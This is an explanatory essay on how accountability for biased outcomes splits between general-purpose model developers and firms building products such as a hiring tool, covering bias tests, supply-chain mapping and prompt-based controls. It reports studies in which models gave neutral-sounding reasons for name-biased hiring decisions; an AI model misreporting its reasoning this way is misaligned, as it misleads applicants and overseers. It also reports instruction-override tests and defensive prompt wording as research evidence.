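# Dividing accountability between developers of general-purpose AI and practitioners who cannot modify the model

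## Who builds, who deploys, and why the split is hard

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other organisations build it into many different products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A few companies train such models, and far more organisations build on them. A software company might make an app that summarises doctors' visits, for example, or a recruitment firm might make a tool that sorts applications. When one of these products treats people unfairly, the firm that made it knows exactly what it is for but often cannot change the model. The company that trained the model can, but it may never have heard of the product. How to divide accountability between the two is still debated in law, engineering and ethics.

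### From one task to many

The question of how to divide accountability is fairly new because one organisation used to do all the work. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single organisation, often a single researcher, would collect the data, choose a model, train it and test it. Organisations first outsourced data labelling, then training. Outsourcing accelerated after 2022 because general-purpose models spared businesses the cost of training a powerful model from scratch.

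*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how a builder usually makes a system for one task. The builder starts with the task, gathers past cases with the right answers attached, trains a model to reproduce those answers, and checks it on cases held back from training. Testers know what the system should do and on what kind of input, and others can repeat their checks. The builder also often works alongside the customer. Both can therefore foresee most of the ways a credit-scoring system, for example, might do harm.

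Developers train general-purpose models mainly by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the training text itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hiding a word in "I like ___ sprouts" and having the model predict it. Doing this over enormous amounts of text produces an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks nobody trained the model to do. The EU's AI Act includes this breadth in its definition of a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks".

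A firm can fine-tune a general-purpose model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does). Wang and colleagues point out that the firm can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and that the developer may not know that the firm is doing it, or why. These gaps in knowledge explain much of the later trouble.

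Bommasani and colleagues, who coined the term "foundation model" for this class of model, made two early observations that have held up but favor opposite approaches. Every product adapted from a model inherits its defects, which is a reason to fix them in the model. But it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system on specific users than about a model that could be used anywhere, so there is also reason to focus on the product.

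For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues began with 36 model providers and searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for their dealings with other organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations, and they describe control and resources concentrating at the top of the supply chain while use and risk spread at the bottom. Because the search started from the large providers and covered only public, mostly English-language documents, it probably missed many small firms that only pay for access to a model.

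### An invented case: the hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on a hosted model, meaning the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the firm sends text in and gets text back. The firm builds the software around the model and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that go in before every application.

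The firm tests its tool on 1,000 pairs of applications. The two in each pair are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name. The tool shortlists 300 of the applications that signal group A (30%) and 210 of those that signal group B (21%). The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.70.

Is that more than chance? Economists developed the matched-pair method to test human employers, and Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, apply it to 14 language models. They use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs whose two members received different decisions. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the group A application made the shortlist, and *c* the number in which only the group B application did, the statistic is

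(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

In the invented case *b* − *c* is 90. The totals show only that *b* + *c* lies between 90 (every shortlisted group B application has a shortlisted twin) and 510 (no pair has both members on the list), so the statistic lies between 15.5 and 88. If the tool treated the groups alike and the pairs were independent of one another, a value above 10.8 would turn up less than once in 1,000 tests. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the test does not identify the cause.

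A gap of nine percentage points is large compared with the racial gaps of about three points or less that Gao and colleagues found. It is still plausible, since Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates.

The groups are unnamed here because the direction of such gaps varies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models résumés with identical work histories and found higher average salary estimates for the male versions in every combination of model and evaluator role, by roughly 1% to 3%. Some of that gap came from gendered descriptions the researchers had added along with the names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to score Japanese résumés and found that women's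 names scored higher overall. The studies used different models and asked for different outputs, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a firm cannot assume that somebody else's result describes its own tool.

### What the words mean

The *developer* is the organisation that trains and releases a general-purpose model. The *practitioner* is the person or organisation that builds a product or service on someone else's model and puts it to use. In the invented case, the practitioner is the firm that sells the ranking tool. The employers who buy the tool and the applicants it ranks are further parties. EU law has its own role names, such as provider and deployer, which do not correspond exactly to developer and practitioner.

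*Control* is the ability to change the system's behaviour in a chosen way and to check that the change happened. The firm can add a line to its system prompt in a minute, but it does not know whether the line had any effect until it runs the 1,000 pairs again.

*Accountability* is harder to define, and Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observes that writers on AI use the word in widely varying ways. Here it means having to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. This is close to Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), who treat it as a relation of answerability with three preconditions: recognised authority, interrogation and a limit on power. On that view, someone has to be in a position to ask the questions. A rejected applicant may manage to question the employer, and perhaps the firm, but would find it much harder to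 question the developer.

*Responsibility* has several senses, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates responsibility as a duty, such as a lawyer's duty to a client, from moral responsibility for an action, and both from causal responsibility. The model's training may be a cause of the gap in the hiring tool without anyone at the developer being to blame. The firm may have had a duty to test the tool before selling it, even if the model caused the gap.

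*Liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm or remedy it, is one form of accountability. A party can also be accountable to a regulator or to its customers without owing anyone money.

### Why a practitioner may be unable to change the model

*Limited modifiability* means that a practitioner lacks the techniques, access or resources to fix a known fault by changing the underlying model. A practitioner may be unable to change the model for four different reasons.

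The split is hard partly because practitioners have no access to the weights. Hoffstedde and colleagues note that prompt instructions are among the few remedies open to practitioners using models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, since fine-tuning and edits to the model's internal representations require the weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what the customer may adjust. Lack of access can rule out effective remedies. Karvonen and Marks found the internal signals that correlate with race and gender and neutralised them while the model ran, and hiring gaps fell to under one percentage point in most settings. A hiring firm that uses a hosted model cannot try this because it has no access to the model's internals. Firms that hold the weights can make more significant changes, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out, and the original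 developer then has less oversight of what they do.

Sometimes nobody knows how to fix a fault in a model, including its developer. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that even the owners of the leading models only weakly understand their capabilities and limitations. Their example is "hallucination", in which a model confidently states something false. Hallucinations have become rarer, but no developer can yet reduce them to a chosen level by spending a given sum. Even with full access to the weights, a practitioner could not fix this kind of fault either.

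In other cases, the technique exists but the practitioner cannot afford it. Wang and colleagues estimate that training large general-purpose models takes roughly 100 times the computing power that earlier systems needed, so a small firm will not be able to train a replacement. Fine-tuning costs far less, but it still requires suitable examples, someone who knows how to do it, and new tests to check what else has changed.

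The last reason is a lack of permission. A firm may have the weights, know the method and have the money, but the terms of use may still prohibit what it plans to do. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI and Accountability*, warns companies that build on open models to look for acceptable-use restrictions in the licence, and for liability provisions that shift accountability between them and the supplier. It is unclear how often such terms block repairs that practitioners want to make, and there is much less evidence on this cause than on access.

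The distinction matters because a different party can remove each obstacle.

| What the practitioner lacks | What would remove the obstacle | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Release of the weights, a fine-tuning service, or a repair by the developer | Developer |
| A known technique | New research; until then, keeping the model out of that use | Researchers; for the use itself, both parties |
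| Resources or skill | Money, hired expertise, or a shared repair | Practitioner, with help |
| Permission | Different terms, or a different model | Developer, or the practitioner by switching |

Limited modifiability prevents practitioners from repairing the model, but they still have choices. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, whereas removing names from the résumés eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women. This work-around leaves the model unchanged, so the fault can return if another detail in the résumé reveals gender. The practitioner can also decline to sell the product.

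### Control in one place, knowledge in another

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition (the person had enough control over the action) and the epistemic condition (the person knew enough about the action and its consequences). Usually we expect the same person to meet both. With general-purpose models, the developer controls the model but doesn't know how it will be used in a given case, and the practitioner who does know can't modify it.

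A developer can test a model for bias and still miss bias that appears in deployment. Karvonen and Marks took model and prompt combinations that showed little bias in simple hiring tests and added details a real employer would include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. A developer who ran only the simple test would have found almost nothing to repair. Such a gap is hard to attribute to either the model or the product alone, since it took both to produce it.

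Wang and colleagues call foreseeability a bedrock limit on legal liability, and note that nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes planned over the phone. They still assign AI developers some responsibility, because these companies can control what they release and are few enough to have immense market power. The telephone comparison also looks weak for hiring. Researchers have been publishing tests of language models on résumés for several years, so a developer can foresee that someone is using its model to rank applicants. It cannot foresee the prompt a particular firm will write or the instructions a particular employer will give.

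The practitioner's knowledge is also limited because it goes out of date. Gao and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured applicants with distinctively White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured those with distinctively Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. A firm that moved its tool from each model to the next would have had three different results without changing its own code. Hopkins and colleagues use the term *dispersed control* for the wider condition in which a downstream party cannot undo an upstream change by altering its own component.

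Lee, Kwon and Cha (2024) propose in *Sharing Accountability of Versatile AI Systems* that accountability be divided between developers and practitioners according to their capabilities. That seems right as a starting point, but capabilities are partly a matter of choice. A developer can decide to open up access or to study how customers use its model, and a practitioner can decide to hire a tester. A division that treated present capabilities as fixed would excuse whichever party had done the least to improve its own. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA found good reasons to hold both accountable. It wanted developers to pass on the intended uses and deployers to report back on refinements and actual effects.

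The party that should fix the gap in the hiring tool may not be the one that should answer for it. The developer might be the only party able to repair the model, but the firm chose to sell a ranking tool and is the one that an employer or a court can easily reach.

The first step in dividing responsibility is to list the parties in the chain and what each can change, because this determines who could be responsible. The next is to test what the firm can achieve with prompts, filters and steering, and what fine-tuning can add, since the firm's claim that it can't fix the problem needs checking. The results depend partly on how openly the developer has released the model. It makes sense to choose a rule for dividing responsibility only after these tests, and to check that a duty on one party does not give the other a reason to do less. Whatever the rule, the law already imposes some duties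 before deployment, and the firm will need information and commitments from the developer to meet its share. If applicants have lost interviews in the meantime, someone also has to decide who answers to them and who compensates them.

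## Mapping the chain and what each party can change

Dividing responsibility for the hiring tool first requires a list of its parts and the organisations that run them. Hopkins and colleagues draw such a chain as a directed graph. Each component, such as a model or a dataset, is a node, with an arrow to every component that depends on it. A component's *parents* feed directly into it. Its *ancestors* are its parents, their parents, and so on. In one of their examples, a program that recognises characters in scanned documents feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that predicts how good each candidate is, which feeds a hiring tool.

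The invented firm's chain looks much like this. Suppose the firm buys a document reader from a specialist vendor to turn uploaded résumés into plain text. The firm's software sends that text to the developer's model along with the system prompt and the employer's settings, such as the job description and the number of people to shortlist. The model returns a score for each applicant, and the firm's ranking code sorts the applicants by score and applies a cut-off.

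```
training data --> model (developer) --+
document reader (vendor) -------------+--> ranking tool --> shortlist
system prompt (firm) -----------------+      (firm)        (employer)
settings (employer) ------------------+
```

Hopkins and colleagues include only models and datasets in their graphs. That leaves out too much here, because a prompt or a setting can also change who gets an interview. But a map of everything the firm pays for would include too much, since some suppliers provide only supporting services that do not meaningfully affect outcomes (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*). A workable test is whether replacing a component with a competitor's version could change who gets shortlisted. By this test, the map would include the document reader but not the firm's payment processor.

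For each component on the map, the next step is to record who can do four things:

- inspect it, which means looking at the weights, code or instructions themselves (the firm has sent 1,000 pairs of applications through the model, but that only shows it the outputs);
- change it;
- undo a change that someone else has made to it, or cancel out the effect;
- withdraw it, either for every customer or just from one product.

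What a party can change and what it can undo need separate entries, because a party can often do one without the other. The firm can rewrite its prompt every day, but it cannot bring back last month's model unless the developer still offers it. The entries should reflect the contract as well as the technology. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers using their service agreements to reserve the right to change or withdraw a product at will, and small customers usually have to accept the standard terms.

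### Components that do not come apart

A fault in an AI supply chain does not always belong to one component. Hopkins and colleagues compare these chains to a blended soup. Lego bricks, by contrast, keep their shape and colour when joined, so a broken one is easy to spot. Formally, let *h*ᵥ be the operation that produces component *v* from its parents, and let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be its ancestors. The chain is non-modular if two different sets of operations, (*h*ᵥ, *h*ₐ₁, *h*ₐ₂, …) and (*h*′ᵥ, *h*′ₐ₁, *h*′ₐ₂, …), give *v* exactly the same behaviour. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell which set produced it.

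The gap of nine percentage points in the hiring tool could arise in two ways. The model may give lower scores to names that signal group B, or the reader may garble those names more often and the model may give lower scores to garbled text. The shortlist would look the same in both cases.

The firm can learn more by replacing components, first separately and then together, and running the pairs again each time. Suppose the gap falls from nine points to three with a different reader, to two with a different model, and to one with both replaced. The reader then seems to account for six points and the model for seven, a total of 13 points, which is more than the whole gap. This happens because most of the gap appears only when these two components are used together. Averaging over the two orders of replacement would assign 3.5 points to the reader and 4.5 to the model, but this is a convention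 for dividing the total and doesn't show what caused the gap. Anyone who proposes to divide blame by percentages should have to say which convention they are using.

In this example, reducing the gap is easier than deciding who is to blame for it. The firm can remove two thirds of the gap without the developer's help by replacing only the reader.

### Changes that a practitioner cannot undo

Hopkins and colleagues also define dispersed control formally, on the assumption that a different organisation runs each component. Let *A*ₘ be the ancestors of *v* that are at most *m* arrows away, and let *H*ᵥ be the set of operations open to whoever runs *v* (with *H*ₐ the same for each ancestor *a*). Write *B* for the behaviour of *v* that results from a given choice of operations. Then *m*-dispersed control exists at *v* if there are changes *h*′ₐ ∈ *H*ₐ, for the ancestors *a* in *A*ₘ, such that

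*B*(*h*′ᵥ, {*h*′ₐ}) ≠ *B*(*h*ᵥ, {*h*ₐ}) for every *h*′ᵥ ∈ *H*ᵥ.

The upstream parties could change the system's behaviour in a way that the downstream party could not reverse by changing its own component.

Suppose the firm's code uses only the model's score and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. Applicant X scores 72 and applicant Y scores 68, so only X makes the list. If the developer updates the model and every score rises by five, the firm can move the cut-off to 75 and get its old shortlist back. If the update instead gives both applicants a score of 70, no cut-off will separate them, and the firm cannot recover the difference between them from the score alone.

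The answer depends heavily on *H*ᵥ, the set of things the practitioner can do. If the firm also fed years of experience into its ranking code, it might be able to separate X and Y again. Fine-tuning would add more options, but Hopkins and colleagues found in an experiment with image classifiers that choices made in the original model still limited what fine-tuned versions could achieve.

The definition has limited use as evidence because it requires only that *some* irreversible change be possible. A developer could always replace its hosted model with one that gives everybody the same score, so nearly every product on a hosted model meets the definition. It also demands a return to exactly the old behaviour, which is more than most practitioners need. The hiring firm, for example, would accept a different shortlist if the gap were small. A firm that says "we have no control over the model"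 may therefore be formally correct and still be able to fix the fault. For the map, it is more useful to ask about particular changes, such as the last update or the retirement of the current version.

### How far each party can see

A party can only map the components it knows about. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the *accountability horizon*, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". Organisations generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. This limit applies in both directions along the chain. The hiring firm knows its vendor and the developer but probably not who labelled the developer's data. The developer knows that the firm has an account but may know nothing about the employers, let alone the applicants.

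Hopkins and colleagues use the same idea to define *hidden interactions*. If a party knows only the components within *m* arrows of its own, any interaction involving components further away is hidden from it. Suppose the reader's vendor sends difficult scans to a subcontractor that runs the developer's model. The firm knows both of its direct suppliers and thinks they are independent. When the developer updates the model, the reading and the ranking both change on the same day. The firm asks the vendor what it changed, and the vendor truthfully answers that it changed nothing.

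*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business at the end of a chain may not know about risks that arose earlier. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of technologies and appear only once the system is in use. A contract can address the first problem by obliging suppliers to pass on what they know. In the other two cases the supplier doesn't know about the risk, so somebody has to test the assembled product.

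Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes risk management "difficult if not impossible", because a proper assessment requires knowing both how the technology was made and how people will use it. This seems too strong for the hiring tool, since the firm found its gap without knowing anything about the model's training. But the firm cannot explain the gap or predict whether the next update will widen it. Information passed along the chain may also lose accuracy, as Hopkins and colleagues found for explanations of individual decisions.

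Some measures reveal more of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could check customers' identities and purposes when they sign up, as banks do, and monitor for misuse. They concede that these steps reveal only one or two more links. The firm can also ask its suppliers which other suppliers they use. If it gets no answer, it should write "unknown" on the map, because a blank space would suggest that there are no other suppliers.

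Public records can help map the part of the chain around the largest companies. Cen and colleagues started with 36 model providers and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. After they removed organisations that appeared fewer than three times and relationships that were unclear or irrelevant, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. They reviewed 50 extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every field they checked, one described an established relationship as proposed, and four had sources they could not check.

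The most connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. Ties that concern models involve 1,204 companies but are as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. These figures measure documented dealings, not sales, and they count a relationship once for each month in which documents mention it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which appears in 48 months, therefore weighs far more than a contract mentioned in only one month. The concentration still matters for accountability because a change at one of these companies can affect many products at once.

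The data also include indirect supply. ByteDance, for instance, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so a ByteDance customer could be three steps from the developer. A practitioner could use the dataset to identify a large supplier's own suppliers, but would be unlikely to find the subcontractor behind its document reader, because about 80% of the ties appear in only one document and small suppliers rarely make the news.

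### Layers between the applicant and the model

Even the part of the chain between the user and the model contains several components. Neumann and Singh, in *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), describe a hypothetical mental health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and the chatbot's memory adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and working late. These trigger a workplace counselling procedure in the therapeutic guidelines. A safety filter then combines all of this and escalates the case as potential burnout. The escalation may be the right response, but a test of the model would show only that it can recognise distress, and a test of the finished chatbot would show only the escalation. Neither test would show how a remark about a stressful moment became a high-priority case.

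In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call this accumulation of effects a *cascade* and sort the changes into five kinds. A layer can add information, alter how the model processes it, bring in details about the user, remove something, or change how the result is presented. The hiring tool has most of these. The reader removes the layout of the résumé, the system prompt alters how the model weighs experience, the employer's job description adds information, and the ranking code turns scores into an ordered list. Each party usually sees only its own layer.

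Some layers also take priority over others. *Caught in the Cascade* gives the example of OpenAI's "chain of command", in which the company's instructions take priority over the practitioner's, which take priority over the user's. If the hiring firm tells the model to ignore names and a higher-priority instruction conflicts with that, the firm's instruction may have no effect, and the firm may never find out why.

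Both papers argue from examples and do not measure how often cascades cause harm. Testing the whole product can reveal a gap, as the firm's test of 1,000 pairs did, but it cannot locate the cause. The firm can make the cause easier to find by saving what crosses each boundary it controls: the text that leaves the reader, the text sent to the model and the score that comes back. These records matter more when the product uses AI agents, which can choose tools while they run. The chain may then differ between applicants, and a map the firm drew in advance will show only what could have happened.

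### Duties that nobody owns

So far the map shows what each party can do, but not whether anyone thinks a given task is theirs. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one were men.

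The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always placed the job of dealing with it somewhere else in the chain. A researcher working on a general method for improving models could think of no worrying use beyond the ways anyone can abuse machine learning. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components knew the output might be biased, but expected the next engineer to know this too and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Near the end of the chain, a technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, which made it possible to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

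Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modular work. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into parts that hide their inner details, so that each person can work on one part without understanding the rest. This is a sensible way to write software, but the engineers also treated harm as a detail inside somebody else's part. The division of labour reinforced the habit. One participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had allocated time for it, and some teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors. The wish to grow had a similar effect, since a company that knows each of its customers today does not expect to know them all once it has 10,000.

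The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and participants' introductions, so the study cannot show how common the attitude is. The interviews also predate the release of ChatGPT. General-purpose models have since put more distance between the people at the top of the chain and the eventual uses, which would probably strengthen the effect, but this is a guess. The study also contains counterexamples. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. Nearly half the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that people take on a duty when it is clearly assigned to them.

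On a map of the hiring tool, the same attitude would appear as a duty with no name next to it. The developer tests its model for bias, the vendor tests whether its reader copies text accurately, and the firm tests its tool with the default settings. An employer then sets the tool to accept only the top 10% of applicants and assumes that someone has tested that, but nobody has tested the combination that ranks real people. A list of components would not reveal this gap, because the missing duty belongs to the link between the firm and the employer. So it helps to write duties on the map's arrows as well, showing who must test the combination, who must announce a change, and who must repeat the test afterwards.

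The name should identify a person or a post, since responsibility can also disappear inside an organisation. The framework of AI unaccountability in *No One to Blame* (2026) includes both gaps between the organisations in a supply chain and dilution of responsibility among the teams and levels of a single organisation.

Widder and Nafus consider three ways forward. The first is to keep work modular but have each party add what it knows to a document passed along with the model. The second is to strengthen the connections between companies, for example by having customers routinely question their suppliers and put obligations into contracts. The third and most radical is to abandon modular work and build each system with the people it will affect. Their example is a patient intake form that took 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers, then six months of meeting every other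 week. A small firm that rents a general-purpose model cannot work like that with the developer, though it could with employers and applicants. For most practitioners, strengthening connections between companies looks like the realistic choice.

### The table for the hiring tool

The table below covers the case where the developer hosts the model itself. A cloud company that resold access would need its own row.

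| Component | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who else can undo or offset a change | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Vendor | Vendor | Firm, by correcting the text or switching vendor | Vendor for everyone; firm for its own tool |
| General-purpose model | Developer | Developer; firm within limits, if the developer sells fine-tuning | Firm, by using an older version while it lasts; perhaps by prompt or cut-off (untested) | Developer for everyone; firm for its own tool |
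| Developer's instructions and filters | Developer | Developer | Unknown | Developer |
| System prompt | Firm | Firm | Nobody else | Firm |
| Ranking code and cut-off | Firm | Firm | Nobody else | Firm |
| Employer's settings | Employer and firm | Employer, within the options the firm offers | Firm, by resetting or blocking them | Employer; firm |

The firm cannot modify the model, but it can change the product around it. It can insert a step between the reader and the model, such as one that removes names. It also decides which settings employers may choose and can remove any component from its product. Only the developer can inspect the model and repair it for every customer. The table does not include applicants, although they are the people who lose interviews.

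Undoing a change also doesn't help if the fault was there from the start. The firm does not know whether the gap appeared with an update or has been in every version of the model. Running the same pairs on an older version, if the developer still offers one, would help settle that. The table is accurate only for the day the firm draws it up, so each entry needs a date, and someone needs to be responsible for rechecking it after every update.

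The entry marked "untested" matters most for the dispute between the two companies. Until someone measures how much a prompt or a cut-off can reduce the gap, the firm's claim that only the developer can fix it is a guess, as would be a reply from the developer that the firm just needs a better prompt.

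## Testing how far prompts, filters and steering control the model

The hiring firm cannot change the model's weights, but it can use several other controls. Most need only the ability to send text to the model and get text back.

| Control | How it works | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions precede every application | Text in, text out |
| Examples in the prompt | Sample applications with suitable scores show the model what to do | Text in, text out |
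| Retrieved documents | Software finds relevant documents, such as the employer's job grades, and adds them to the prompt | Text in, text out, and a collection to search |
| Input filter | Software removes or rewrites text before it reaches the model | The practitioner's own code |
| Output filter | Software checks each answer and passes or blocks it | The practitioner's own code |
| Activation steering | Software changes the model's internal signals while it runs | The weights, or a host that offers steering |

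System prompts, examples and retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) note in *SyRuP* that models follow system prompts only implicitly, which may not be enough when the prompt is complex. They train a small extra component to rate how well each candidate next word fits the system prompt, and use the ratings to adjust the model's choice. The model's weights stay the same, but the method needs the candidates and their scores at every step, so a firm that receives only finished text cannot use it.

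*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of real system prompts, describes the prompt as the main control available to product teams. The leaked prompts in its collection are mostly operational instructions, with much less about values or refusals. A fairness instruction like the one the hiring firm needs is probably less common.

### How reliably models follow system prompts

Some of the best evidence on large models comes from tests in which a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the hiring tool, such a conflict would arise if the firm's prompt told the model to ignore age and an employer's settings asked for "young, energetic" people. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 499 conflicts between system and user instructions five times on each of 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did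 so 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. A practitioner's choice of model therefore affects how much control a prompt gives them.

The wording of the system prompt also affects compliance. On 99 scenarios, average compliance was 78.3% when the prompt only stated the rule and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. For Qwen, the firmer wording raised compliance from 33.1% to 70.6%. A practitioner who has tried only a plain statement of the rule therefore has not shown that prompting fails. A stricter version that also prescribed an exact refusal averaged 85.0%, but models had to meet an additional requirement to pass, so the drop does not mean that they broke the original rule more often.

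Reliability also falls as the prompt gets longer. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as required words and an exact number of paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 93.8% of trials with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. No other model managed more than 2% with 80. If Sonnet followed each rule independently at the rate implied by the 10-rule trials, it would satisfy all 80 about 60% of the time (0.938⁸), so adding rules seems to make each one less reliable. A fairness instruction that works alone may fail as the last line of a long prompt, so the firm needs to test the whole prompt.

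Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of Eliav's models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth, so these results don't support general advice about where to put the rules.

Eliav also tested how well models answer questions from supplied documents, using a fictional encyclopaedia that no model could have memorised. Up to about 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), all five models answered almost every question correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's accuracy was 38% when the documents were in plain text and 82% to 87% in three other formats. None of the models invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts, though near their limits they often declined to answer. A résumé and a job description are far shorter than this, but an entire applicant pool in a single prompt might reach these lengths.

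*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) reports much lower scores from its test of 16 models that process images as well as text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place with 36.2% on its overall measure of how well models follow the system message. Adding a system message also reduced accuracy on the underlying tasks by 30% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 83.1 to 52.4. GPT-5.4 scored 98% on one test of following system prompts and 36% on another, so the hiring firm could not predict from either figure how its own prompt will perform. Because accuracy fell, the firm also has reason to check that a fairer ranking still picks out qualified people.

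The developer can make prompts work better by training the model further. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions and raised its adherence to the higher-priority one by 10 points on average. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls reliable prioritisation of instructions a key part of safe deployment. That position would make it hard for OpenAI to treat a model's failure to follow a clear prompt as purely the customer's problem.

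Good scores on these tests do not show that a fairness instruction will work. Anyone can see when a model uses a word the prompt banned, but a reader can't tell from a hiring score of 62 whether the applicant's name affected it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. They also tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, and found them all unreliable once the hiring task became realistic.

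Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an instruction to ignore gender, which made little difference overall, though the results varied by model. They measured the advantage for women's names as the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With the instruction, this advantage fell from 0.38 to 0.29 in GPT-4o and from 0.31 to 0.24 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama 3.3 70B.

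Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that even careful prompting cannot fully compensate for biased or incomplete training data. They are probably right, but the firm still needs to measure how much of its own gap a prompt can remove.

### Bias that a system prompt can add

A system prompt can also introduce bias. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models who the user was, in either the system prompt or the user's message. They used 50 descriptions, such as "a Christian" or "a union leader". They then had each model describe all 50 groups and, in 40 invented scenarios, rank four cases by priority for a scarce resource.

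For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that any audience received, then averaged these gaps. The average was higher with the system prompt in five models and almost unchanged in GPT-4o-mini. Rankings also differed. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which, without ties, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs agree, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In five of the six models, system prompts moved rankings further from the default across the scenarios than user messages did.

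The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the description. The extra instruction may account for some of the effect the researchers attribute to position. The study tested models from 2024. Its descriptions concern the person asking, not the people being ranked, so it does not measure hiring bias directly.

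If the hiring firm's prompt describes the employer or its staff, the firm can check the effect of those lines by running its test pairs with and without them. It cannot do this for instructions added by the developer or a reseller, because it cannot see or remove them.

### Steering the model from inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To steer a model, an engineer first looks for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait, such as enthusiasm. A simple method runs the model on enthusiastic and on neutral text, averages the activations for each, and subtracts one average from the other. If *v* is an activation, *u* the direction and *α* the chosen strength, the steered activation is

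*v*′ = *v* + *α u*.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's internals gives better control than a written request. Their paper, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduces a benchmark called SteerEval. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and targets from three domains: personality, sentiment and language features.

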